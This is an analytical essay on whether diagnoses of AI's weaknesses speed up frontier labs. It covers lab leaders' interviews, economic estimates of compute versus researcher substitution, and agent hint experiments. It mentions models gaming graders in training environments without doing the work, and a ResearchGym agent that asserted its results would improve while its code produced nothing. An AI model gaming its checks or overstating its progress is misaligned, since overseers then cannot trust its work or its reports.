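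The two interviews differ less than their headings suggest. In both, he says that hardware is not what stops research and that he wants a deeper understanding of why networks behave as they do. But his opinion of the existing approach changed. At OpenAI he expected it to go extremely far, though probably not all the way to AGI in that exact form. By the time he was at SSI, he expected it to go some distance and "peter out". SSI had raised $3 billion in total, while public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments alone at $5 to 6 billion a year, so SSI could win only if ideas mattered more than compute. He may well have founded the company because he already believed they did, but he also had a stake in that being true.

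One of his remarks supports Ruthenis more directly. Sutskever, himself a builder, thinks the single word "scaling" shaped the field because people could tell from it what to do. But there was also evidence for scaling, in published curves that showed steady improvement with size and in GPT-3 itself. Companies loved scaling, he said, because more data and compute bring a predictable return, whereas telling researchers to go and discover something does not. Executives also knew what to buy, which they would not learn from a statement like "models generalise badly".

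### Compute, engineering and money

Amodei has held nearly the opposite view since 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He summarised it for Patel as saying that all the cleverness and claims that "we need a new method to do something" don't matter very much. He remembered listing seven things that do: computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that keeps rewarding further improvement, and two technical measures to keep the arithmetic stable.

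Several of the seven are things that a person has to think of. Amodei's example is the change from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI models. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of text, which he recalled as fan fiction, and it did poorly on other kinds of writing. Models began to generalise only when the researchers trained them on a broad range of text from the internet. A critic who said in 2018 that language models needed more varied training text would have correctly named a missing ingredient. Amodei counts this as part of scale, while Sutskever might call it an insight, so they disagree partly about what counts as an idea.

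Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's plans for spending on compute are cautious beside those of the biggest technology companies, and that Amodei explained this in the same interview by saying that even a slight miscalculation could sink the company. So Anthropic is short of compute partly because it is limited in how much money it can safely commit before it knows its future revenue. Naming what AI lacks does not ease that limit, and a diagnosis that frightened investors would tighten it.

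Karpathy emphasized engineering. When Patel asked what the bottlenecks were for agents, he answered, "Actually making it work". He thought the problems were tractable but difficult, and estimated that they would take a decade, based on about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. Patel had remarked that an outsider can easily see that continual learning is missing, but has no idea whether adding it should take five years or fifty.

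Karpathy also recalled that in OpenAI's early days, when much of the field was teaching programs to play games, he doubted that games would lead to AGI. He wanted an agent that could do office work, so as part of a project called Universe he worked on one that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The attempt came far too early. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Today's computer-using agents work because developers build them on language models, which can already interpret much of what is on the screen.

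Karpathy now regards the years on games as a misstep for the whole field, which supports Ruthenis's claim that builders follow fashion. Yet he had the better diagnosis, worked inside a leading laboratory, and got to try it. His attempt failed because it lacked a model with a rich enough grasp of language and the world. In the formula's terms, every factor but one was favourable, and no months were gained.

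None of these men recalls neglecting a direction until outsiders pressed him to pursue it. If diagnoses helped a good deal, one would expect to hear such accounts sometimes. Sutskever came closest when he told Patel that Patel had been right to advocate continual learning more than other people did, but he did not say he had learned this from Patel. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence, since the head of a laboratory gains little by crediting a podcaster.

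Each leader's account also suits his own organisation. Hassabis, who expects to need both scale and breakthroughs, told Kantrowitz that Google has enough strong researchers to pursue both as hard as possible. Amodei's view reassures investors that their money will produce progress. The leaders' admissions of weakness are more credible than their theories about what limits progress, because a company gains little by telling customers that its product forgets things.

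### What they keep to themselves

Patel asked how training would have to change for models to learn as people do. Sutskever said he had a lot of opinions about it, but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and this was one of them.

By then Sutskever had already named the missing ability and described a symptom, a coding model that fixes one bug by introducing a second and then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He had also suggested part of a mechanism. People have a robust inner sense of how well they are doing, so a teenager learning to drive can correct herself without a teacher. Such a sense is called a value function, and it lets a learner judge an attempt before it is over. Sutskever did not disclose the principle that he thinks would make this work in a machine. Hassabis stopped at about the same point. He offered Kantrowitz "some clues" about continual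 learning, chiefly that DeepMind's game-playing systems had learned from their own experience and that one might combine their methods with large models.

These two leaders will name the missing ability where all their competitors can hear, but they guard the details that follow. They would presumably keep the name quiet if they believed it alone would help a rival much. The names were already widely known, so repeating them revealed little, which also suggests that another outsider who repeats them adds little.

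Their reticence about the rest is hard to explain if ideas are worthless. Laboratories may be hiding test results, the knowledge of which ideas are correct, which Gao said was scarce. But that does not fully explain Sutskever's secrecy. He described SSI's ideas as promising ones that he was still investigating, and said that the company would have something worthy if they turned out to be correct. Either he thinks that an unproven mechanism is valuable to competitors when it comes from someone with his record, or a year of progress at SSI had already told him more than he let on. An outsider cannot tell which, or whether the ideas are any good.

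In the earlier interview, Sutskever told Patel he thought each promising direction would take longer to rediscover because companies were publishing less than before. He expected companies to converge on near-term work, diverge on longer-term work and converge again once some of it succeeded. Secrecy between laboratories gives outsiders more time in which a correct hint could matter, but also makes them less likely to have one. Sutskever saw no reason in principle why academics could not contribute insights about capabilities, but said they seldom did. He suggested that it may be easier to see what needs doing from inside a company.

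### What they pay for

Laboratories spend heavily on known weaknesses. Much of the money goes on training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises. An environment might include a copy of a spreadsheet program, several hundred tasks such as building a table of revenue by region, and an automatic grader for each task. The model tries a task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored well. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and at old and new laboratories. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

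The laboratories' purchases show which failures they have noticed. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026), the industry analysts AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel estimated that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, to develop an agent that could use a browser. They believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers and had long given computer use a high priority, and that researchers at Google DeepMind were buying environments for coding and computer use. OpenAI released its agent in July 2025. When Karpathy said publicly three months later that agents could not use computers, he was right that they did it badly, but the laboratories were already paying to fix the problem.

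According to Barber and Denain, the hard part is execution. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to make, and one supplier estimates that training on it uses about $2,400 of compute, so a bad task wastes compute as well as the money spent making it. Models find ways to satisfy the grader without doing the work, and stopping them takes many rounds of revision. Experts are fairly easy to hire, but someone has to manage them, keep them motivated and check that they aren't using a chatbot to write the tasks. One founder called maintaining quality while growing "the number one bottleneck". Founders of environment companies have an interest in saying so, however, and compute still costs far more. OpenAI is forecast to spend around $19 billion on research compute in 2026.

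In all these cases, the laboratories are responding to symptoms. When a model fails at spreadsheets, the laboratory buys spreadsheet exercises. The interviewer asked Amodei whether this also addresses the deeper gap that Sutskever and Sutton describe: if a model that learns on the fly is near, why teach it one office program after another? Amodei answered that Anthropic is not trying to cover every skill. It wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as GPT-2 did after training on a broad range of text. If he is right, the purchases also remedy the deeper weakness. Otherwise, a billion dollars' worth of exercises could hide it for years, because each new set makes the models look better at whatever people last complained about.

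Laboratories try to keep secret which training data and environments they want. Barber and Denain report that laboratories are building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. An exclusive contract costs four or five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell to competitors. When Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of training data, several other laboratories largely stopped using it. According to Kourabi and Dylan Patel, they did not want Meta to see which data they wanted most. These companies discuss their models' failings in interviews, but they protect the order in which they are working on them. Ruthenis's argument depends on that order being valuable. But a critic's priorities usually aren't backed by private experiments or large sums of money, as a rival laboratory's are.

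## Measurements of what limits frontier research

Laboratory leaders disagree about whether they are short of ideas or compute. Economists have tried to find out which by studying what the laboratories buy. They want to know whether AI systems that did AI research could speed up progress without more chips, or whether a shortage of compute would hold those systems back. The same measurements bear on the value of a published diagnosis of what AI lacks, because a diagnosis also adds ideas without adding compute.

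### Thinking and compute in one formula

A production function is a formula for how much a firm gets out of its inputs. For AI research, economists usually take two inputs: K, the compute used for research, and L, the thinking that researchers do. The standard formula is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is the resulting research effort, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. When σ is near 0, each input is useless without the other, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, one can largely replace the other. A laboratory with few chips could then do nearly as well by thinking harder about which experiments to run. (At exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, and economists use K^γ × L^(1−γ) instead.)

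Suppose a laboratory starts with K = 1, L = 1 and equal weights, so that F = 1. It then doubles the thinking, so that L = 2, and buys no more chips. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33. The table gives F for other cases with K = 1.

| σ | Twice the thinking | Ten times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
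| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | No ceiling |

An elasticity of substitution below 1 always caps the speed-up, but the cap can be high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that with ρ = −0.2 (the 0.83 row), an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times.

A diagnosis adds only a little thinking, and for small additions σ hardly matters. In every row except the top one, 1 per cent more thinking raises F by half a per cent, because the weight on thinking is one half. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the percentage gain from 1 per cent more of an input equals that input's share of research spending. It cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about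 a third of the cost of training models. If a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers and an outsider's essay is worth a year of one researcher's work, the essay adds 0.1 per cent to the thinking and about 0.03 per cent to the research effort, which is roughly three hours of a year's progress.

That calculation treats the essay as more of what the laboratory already has. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that formulas measuring research by quantity alone imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A diagnosis matters only if it contains something that another thousand hours of ordinary thinking would not have produced, and L cannot represent that.

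### Two opposite answers from the same four firms

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier laboratories. They collected 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The method relies on prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift gives σ:

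ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(wage/price of compute)

If the relative wage doubles and laboratories respond by using six times as much compute per researcher, σ is about 2.58. If they keep the same mix regardless of prices, σ is 0.

In this baseline model, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which makes thinking and compute strong substitutes. But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer full-size experiments as models grow. A laboratory that triples its research compute, but also trains models with three times the compute, can run no more full-size experiments than before. They therefore built a second version, the frontier-experiments model, which replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run. This is its research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by an allowance for what it can learn from smaller trials. The estimate was then −0.10. A negative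 σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 means that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Both answers come from the same history, but they price compute differently. Calculations became far cheaper relative to a researcher's time, and laboratories bought far more compute per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. But the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as one would expect if they could not manage without it.

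There is no good way to choose between the two models with these data. Laboratories do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments is the same for every firm in every year, so the frontier-experiments model estimates the effect of an input that does not vary in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this result in particular could be badly wrong.

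They also give a reason to doubt the baseline. If it were correct, allowing for the size of the models should not change σ, but it changes it enormously. This is a fair point, but the test is weaker than it looks because research compute is a fixed fraction of training compute. The same uncertain number therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and errors in it could shift the estimate even if the baseline were right. This overlap is also part of the reason the frontier-experiments model fits so well, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation against 86 for the baseline.

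Whitfill and Wu checked their results by restricting the years, using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, and changing how they calculated prices. The frontier-experiments estimates stayed near or below 0. The baseline estimates mostly stayed well above 1, the most important threshold, but with a different measure of compute prices, σ fell to 0.89.

More years of the same kind of data might not help much. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect suggest that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency, the reciprocal of the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, grew about threefold. When these all grow at similar rates, nobody can tell which increase was responsible for the progress. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues describes the earlier findings of Whitfill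 and Wu, two of its nine authors, as inconclusive. For his own model, Tadepalli borrowed a σ of 0.61 from a simulation of the economy and allowed for anything from 0 to 0.83.

### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimated how much OpenAI spent in 2024 on finding out what works, using press accounts of documents the company had shown to investors. According to those accounts, training compute cost $3 billion and research compute cost $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI guessed that "several" meant two, which would bring research compute to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models from the number of chips, the length of the runs and the rental price.

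Final training runs accounted for about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent, of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, later calculated the same share for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before listing on the stock exchange. It was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, although OpenAI had spent more than 20 times as much as either. The remainder includes generating artificial training text and training models that the companies never released, so not all of it is experimental compute in the strict sense. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than a final run does, so their share of the computation is lower than their share of the spending.

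More recent figures are less detailed. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimated from the filing that at least 66 per cent of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Outsiders can't tell how much of that went on experiments. The filing states that customers want more compute than Anthropic has, so any chip used for experiments could have earned money instead. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A shortage measured in 2024 may therefore have eased, unless the experiments have grown as fast as the budget.

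These estimates also affect the value of σ. If most of the compute outside final runs counts as research, OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times its final-run compute, not a third of it, as Whitfill and Wu assumed. The constant in their equation absorbs this error if it stayed the same over the decade. But if the ratio changed, both of their estimates of σ are off by an unknown amount.

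The spending shares are a reason for caution about publishing what AI lacks, because most of a laboratory's research compute goes on work that a reliable hint might shorten. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learned from the leaders what works could reproduce their results for a fraction of the cost. Companies behind the frontier can learn from published papers, rumours and the leaders' models, or just from seeing that something is possible. They should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs.

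MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, fits this prediction. But Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Both followers still spent over three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final runs, and Epoch AI concludes in another article that learning from the leaders does not remove the cost of experiments. These followers had working models to study, which is much more help than any critic gives them. However, a company that saves money on one search may spend it on the next, so hints may have been valuable to it even if its spending shares look the same as everyone else's.

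### Other bottlenecks, and where past gains came from

Two inputs are too few to describe a laboratory, and Cunningham and colleagues add several others that could limit its pace. People could be the limit if AI agents learn to do most of a research project but still lack taste, meaning a sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. The compute for running those agents could also be the limit. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. High-quality data could run short, and so could compute for training runs. A diagnosis of what AI lacks might substitute for taste, and might help a laboratory decide which data to collect, but it cannot provide more compute.

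Even a correct diagnosis may concern only one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, both of which use compute. If they use equal amounts and a new idea eliminates the compute needed for one, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress has to come from the other process. Some parts also have inherently little room to improve. For example, a program that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed.

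A single diagnosis could help a great deal if past gains came from a few large ideas, but very little if they came from many small ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms made it about 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026. The 21 changes in the NanoGPT speedrun brought an average gain of about 14 per cent each. About fifty changes of that size would together produce the full 700-fold speedup.

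Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data, including better-filtered web text and the costly examples used in post-training. If he is right, much of the improvement came from long, unglamorous work that no critic would have thought to name. Cunningham and colleagues think the filtering gave a one-time boost, while post-training data may keep improving, perhaps with help from AI systems that design training exercises.

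They also report work by Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms improved by about 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for models at the frontier. Over five years, that compounds to less than eightfold for small models and nearly a hundredfold for frontier models. Some ideas evidently help much more at scale, so a laboratory that tried them only on small models would underrate them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With compute at 5, raising quality from 5 to 100 would leave capability unchanged. A correct diagnosis of what AI lacks could then go unused for years, until enough compute was available.

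Another possible explanation, which Cunningham and colleagues mention, is that researchers found methods that suit large models because their computers kept getting larger and they needed such methods. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found different methods. Neither explanation shows how many ideas were involved. Measurements of efficiency also leave out abilities that no model yet has, as the speedrun does.

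### Why scarce compute does not make a diagnosis worthless

Gao inferred that another idea is worth little when laboratories already have more than they can test. But a diagnosis can still be useful when compute is scarce if it improves the order in which they test ideas, as Ruthenis argued. A small example shows how much it could save.

Suppose one of 40 research directions will work, each is equally likely to be the one, and builders test them one at a time. The right one is equally likely to come at any point in the order, so they need (1 + 40)/2 = 20.5 tests on average. If someone adds a useless forty-first direction, the average rises to 21. If a critic correctly narrows the 40 to 10, the average falls to 5.5.

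The critic may be wrong, of course. In that case the builders waste 10 tests on the shortlist and then need 15.5 more, on average, to search the other 30, which makes 25.5. If the shortlist contains the right direction with probability q, the expected number of tests is

5.5q + 25.5(1 − q) = 25.5 − 20q

This is less than 20.5 only when q is greater than 0.25. Ten directions picked at random would include the right one with probability 0.25, so a critic has to do better than chance to help. The prices per test in this table are invented.

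| Chance that the shortlist is right (q) | Expected tests | Saving at $10,000 a test | Saving at $10 million a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | $150,000 | $150 million |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | $50,000 | $50 million |
| 0.25 | 20.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 23.5 | −$30,000 | −$30 million |

So when tests are expensive, a reliable pointer is worth more and an unreliable one does more damage. Scarce compute also makes the search take longer. A laboratory with enough chips to test all 40 directions at once finds the answer in one round, with or without a shortlist. If it can test only 10 at a time, it needs 2.5 rounds on average, and a correct shortlist cuts that to one. For this search, a correct shortlist helps as much as having 3.7 times the experimental compute.

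A σ near 0 would still be some evidence against pointers. Whitfill and Wu note that thinking could replace compute by helping researchers choose better experiments. If laboratories that hired more researchers still needed as many experiments, then their researchers were not finding good shortlists, and there is reason to doubt that an outsider would. The estimate cannot measure how much a good shortlist would save.

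The example is also too favourable to the critic, because it assumes that builders start with no idea where to look. If they had their own list of 10, with a 60 per cent chance of including the right answer, they would need 13.5 tests on average. If they replaced it with an outsider's list that had a 50 per cent chance, they would need 15.5, even though the outsider's list was twice as good as chance. Builders' judgement may also be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic staff, who reported that in April 2026 one of the company's models beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time at deciding what to do next in AI research.

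How much a diagnosis narrows the search depends on how specific it is. "Models lack continual learning" does not cut 40 directions to 10 if all 40 are already attempts at continual learning, though an account of the mechanism might. The search is also only part of the work. If each test takes a week and turning the winning direction into a finished model takes another two years, a shortlist of 10 that includes the winner saves on average 15 weeks out of about 124, or 12 per cent.

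Unreliable tests, by contrast, make a correct shortlist more valuable. A correct idea can fail a test because of a bug, as Sutskever complained. If each test of the right direction has only an even chance of showing that it works, and builders repeat the list whenever they finish it without success, they need an average of 60.5 tests to search 40 directions and 15.5 to search 10. A correct shortlist of 10 then saves 45 tests, compared with 15 when tests are reliable. But builders who trust a wrong shortlist may also repeat it several times before they look elsewhere.

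Replacing these invented numbers with real ones would require access to a laboratory. Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind the debate about how thinking and compute combine are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments are the best remedy. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute, or using AI agents in place of the extra staff, which would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. These proposals all vary how much thinking a team has, but not what the team has been told, and no published study measures what a correct or incorrect diagnosis is worth to a frontier laboratory.

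## Experiments that give the researcher a hint

AI agents make a small version of this measurement practical. A person can't unlearn the key idea for solving a problem, but an agent can attempt the same research task many times, sometimes with the idea in its instructions and sometimes without. The attempts that include the idea form the *hint condition*. If they go much better than the others, the agents had lacked the idea. If they go no better, something else was stopping the agents, such as an inability to write working code.

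### Nineteen records from the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun suits this kind of test because its contestants published the program behind each record. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of the records into tasks. In each task, an agent starts with the program that held the previous record and tries to make it faster. The new version must train the same small model to predict text equally well, on the same eight chips.

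Zhao and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Edinburgh, scored each attempt by how much of the human contestants' speed-up it recovered:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

The first improvement cut the training time from 45 minutes to 31.4. An agent that reached 38.2 minutes would score 0.5, and one that saved no time would score 0.

The hints came in three forms. The first was pseudocode, an outline of the new program's steps in a mix of English and code. The second was a prose description of the changes. The third and longest was a mock research paper that included the pseudocode. A language model drafted the hints from the record-holding program, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

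All of these hints are very specific. The prose hint for the first task names the new way of telling the model where each word stands in the text, and gives the new learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. (It also describes a rise in that rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as threefold, so the checking was not perfect.)

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in five scaffolds, programs that call a model repeatedly, run the code it writes and select which version to develop next. They tested six hint conditions (no hint, each hint alone and two combinations) with three repeats, for a total of 6,840 runs of up to 20 hours each.

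Without a hint, every agent recovered less than 20 per cent of the human speed-up on average. The table gives the average percentage that each model recovered with hints, as a range across the five scaffolds.

| Model | Pseudocode | Prose | Mock paper | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40–43 | 16–26 | 12–25 | 24–46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7–20 | 6–10 | 9–20 | 24–41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13–23 | 9–19 | 15–24 | 14–26 |
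| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5–18 | 3–14 | 6–34 | 10–31 |

Pseudocode at least doubled o3-mini's score, so the right hint in the right form can help a lot. With prose hints that described the same changes, o3-mini recovered only about a third to two-thirds as much as it did with pseudocode. The mock papers did no better than the prose, even though they contained the pseudocode. Zhao and colleagues suggest that o3-mini may make poor use of long instructions.

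DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues think it attempted the complicated changes and produced broken code, whereas without a hint it often left the program as it was. It did much better when given all three hints together.

More information did not always help. One record depends on FlexAttention, software that may have been released too late to be in the models' training data. When the researchers added an explanation of it with examples, o3-mini's score on that task fell from 10 per cent to 6, and DeepSeek-R1's from 9 to 7.

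These averages also overstate how well the typical attempt did. When Zhao and colleagues averaged only the middle half of the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to zero. A few successes had raised their overall averages. Across most models and hints, attempts that more closely resembled the human contestants' code tended to save more time, though the correlation was modest. This suggests that the hints were sound and that the agents failed to carry them out.

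Two features of the design make it harder to tell how much the hints helped. The contest's records were public, so some may have been in the models' training data, which would raise the scores without hints and make the hints look less useful. The instructions also required agents without a hint to think of improvements and write a plan before they changed anything, while agents with one went straight to the code. Some of the apparent effect of a hint could therefore come from skipping the plan.

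In the main experiment, each task began with the human contestants' program, however badly the agent had done on the previous one. Zhao and colleagues also made o3-mini carry its own program from one task to the next, with all three hints each time. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, about 20 per cent of the second and none of the third. When it started the second task from the human program, it recovered about 60 per cent of that speed-up. So the same accurate hint helped much less when the agent's program differed from the one the contestants had improved. A company behind the frontier might likewise get less help from a diagnosis of the leaders' models.

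### Longer projects with the method removed

Speedrun tasks consist of changes to one short program. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) set larger projects. They chose five papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025 and rebuilt each paper's starting point, with the data, the tests and the older methods it had beaten, but without its new method. An agent running on GPT-5 then had 12 hours and $10 of model use to invent something better.

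The agent beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs, and on average it completed about a quarter of the 39 sub-tasks in the five projects. To find out why, Garikaparthi and colleagues ran it again with a short description of the paper's core idea, without code, settings or other details. They reasoned that the agent had been choosing the wrong ideas if this hint helped a lot, and failing to carry ideas out if it didn't.

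The table gives the scores on each project's main sub-task as a fraction of the original paper's result.

| Project | Average of three ordinary runs | Best of the three | With the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Splitting up materials-science text | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching images with text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
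| Learning from replayed experience | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Average, counting no result as 0 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.53 |

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that carrying out ideas was a bigger bottleneck than coming up with them. On the continual-learning project, the run with the hint reached 0.89 of the original result. They call this comparable to the best ordinary run, which they put at 0.90, though their table gives 0.94. The hint described a way of splitting each update to a small set of added weights into a size and a direction. The agent implemented this faithfully and reached 78.5 per cent accuracy, while an older method whose code it already had reached 86.8 per cent.

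But the best of three attempts is a high standard for a single hinted result. Compared with the average ordinary run, the hint raised the score from 0.39 to 0.53, which would suggest that ideas mattered too. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because the scores of ordinary runs on a single project ranged from almost zero to near the top of the scale.

With one hinted run and three ordinary ones per project, a useless hint would leave the hinted run a one-in-four chance of being the best. Over five projects, it would come first 1.25 times on average. It actually came first once, on the materials-science text. That is about what a useless hint would produce, but a good hint could easily have produced the same result. Even if the hint raised the chance of coming first to one in two, in about 19 per cent of such experiments the hinted run would come first no more than once.

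The results of individual projects are more informative than the average. In the project on materials-science text, only one of the three runs without a hint produced any result on the main sub-task. The run with a hint completed the sub-task and scored far higher, though still below the older methods. Garikaparthi and colleagues attribute this improvement to an idea that was simple enough to implement.

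In the replay project, a simulated robot learns from a store of its past experiences. The hint described a generator that would add invented experiences to the store, favouring the most useful ones. The agent restated this correctly in its written plan, but the generator never produced anything, so the store of invented experiences stayed empty. The agent sent more than 55 messages checking on progress while its log repeated the same line, and at one point it wrote that "Returns should improve substantially". The run finished with an average return of 71, against 580 for the ordinary runs and about 4,100 for the original method.

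So the hint probably did harm here for the same reason as in DeepSeek-R1's case. The best idea for an expert may be a poor choice for somebody who can't implement it, and agents without the hint chose something easier. Karpathy's early computer-using agent failed in a similar way.

The time-series project had the opposite outcome. One ordinary run beat the original paper using a method the paper had not used, while the hinted run produced no valid result. A correct hint describes one way to succeed, but the solver may find another way more easily.

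Other evidence from ResearchGym supports the view that outsiders can help. Without a hint, the agent kept returning to the same approach. In every one of the more than 20 continual-learning runs that Garikaparthi and colleagues examined, it combined a small set of added weights with a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. The methods had different names but were nearly interchangeable. The agent had often got the idea from the code for older methods, which it could see.

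This is the tunnel vision that Ruthenis attributes to laboratories, although we can't assume that a team of people has it to the same degree. The hint got the agent to try something else, but the result was no better.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the agent another 12 hours and $10, which did not improve the best runs. They also tested OpenAI's Codex program, which ran on GPT-5.2 without any hint and averaged 0.62, compared with 0.53 for the GPT-5 agent with the hint. Better execution may therefore have helped more than the key idea. But this again compares a few erratic runs, and Codex had twice the usual time and budget from the start.

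### What happens to ideas when people test them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports an experiment in which skilled people, rather than agents, carried out the research. Each of 43 researchers received a randomly assigned written proposal, 19 from human experts and 24 from a language model, and spent about 103 hours on average carrying it out. Other experts then reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. Every researcher had an assigned idea, so the experiment cannot measure how much a hint helps, but it does show how well experts can judge an idea before anyone has tried it.

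Reviewers had already scored the same proposals out of ten for an earlier study.

| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas scored higher before people tested them, but lost between one and two points afterward. The human ideas mostly kept their scores, though their overall score dropped. After testing, the human ideas were slightly ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

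An average score can stay steady even when many individual predictions are wrong. Si and colleagues found that an idea's score before testing was mostly a weak guide to its score afterwards. Among the AI's ideas, those rated more exciting before testing even tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards. Reviewers of the untested proposals had often assumed that the experiments would succeed. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments worked, and that they might well not. Reviewers who saw the results noticed missing comparisons, high costs and methods that barely improved on something simpler.

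This supports Gao's claim that researchers lack knowledge of which ideas are correct. It also gives some reason to doubt that public discussion would lead laboratories to prioritize good diagnoses. Specialists could not reliably predict which proposals would do better, even after reading the full method and planned experiments, and people reacting to a paragraph about what AI lacks have much less information. But the proposals all concerned new ways of prompting a language model, and experts may be better at judging larger questions they have studied for years.

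Testing these modest ideas was expensive, even though none of them required training a large model. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for an average project before computing costs.

One project came closer than the rest to starting from a bare diagnosis. The researcher found the assigned idea too vague to carry out without inventing the details of the method. Si and colleagues stopped the project and left it out because its result would have measured the researcher's idea instead of the assigned one. That was right for their purposes, but most public diagnoses are at least as vague as that idea.

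### Hundreds of ideas tested automatically

The same group later replaced the 43 researchers with software. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a model proposes ideas, the same model or another writes the code, and a cluster of chips runs the experiments in parallel. They applied it to a version of the speedrun and to post-training a small model to solve mathematics problems.

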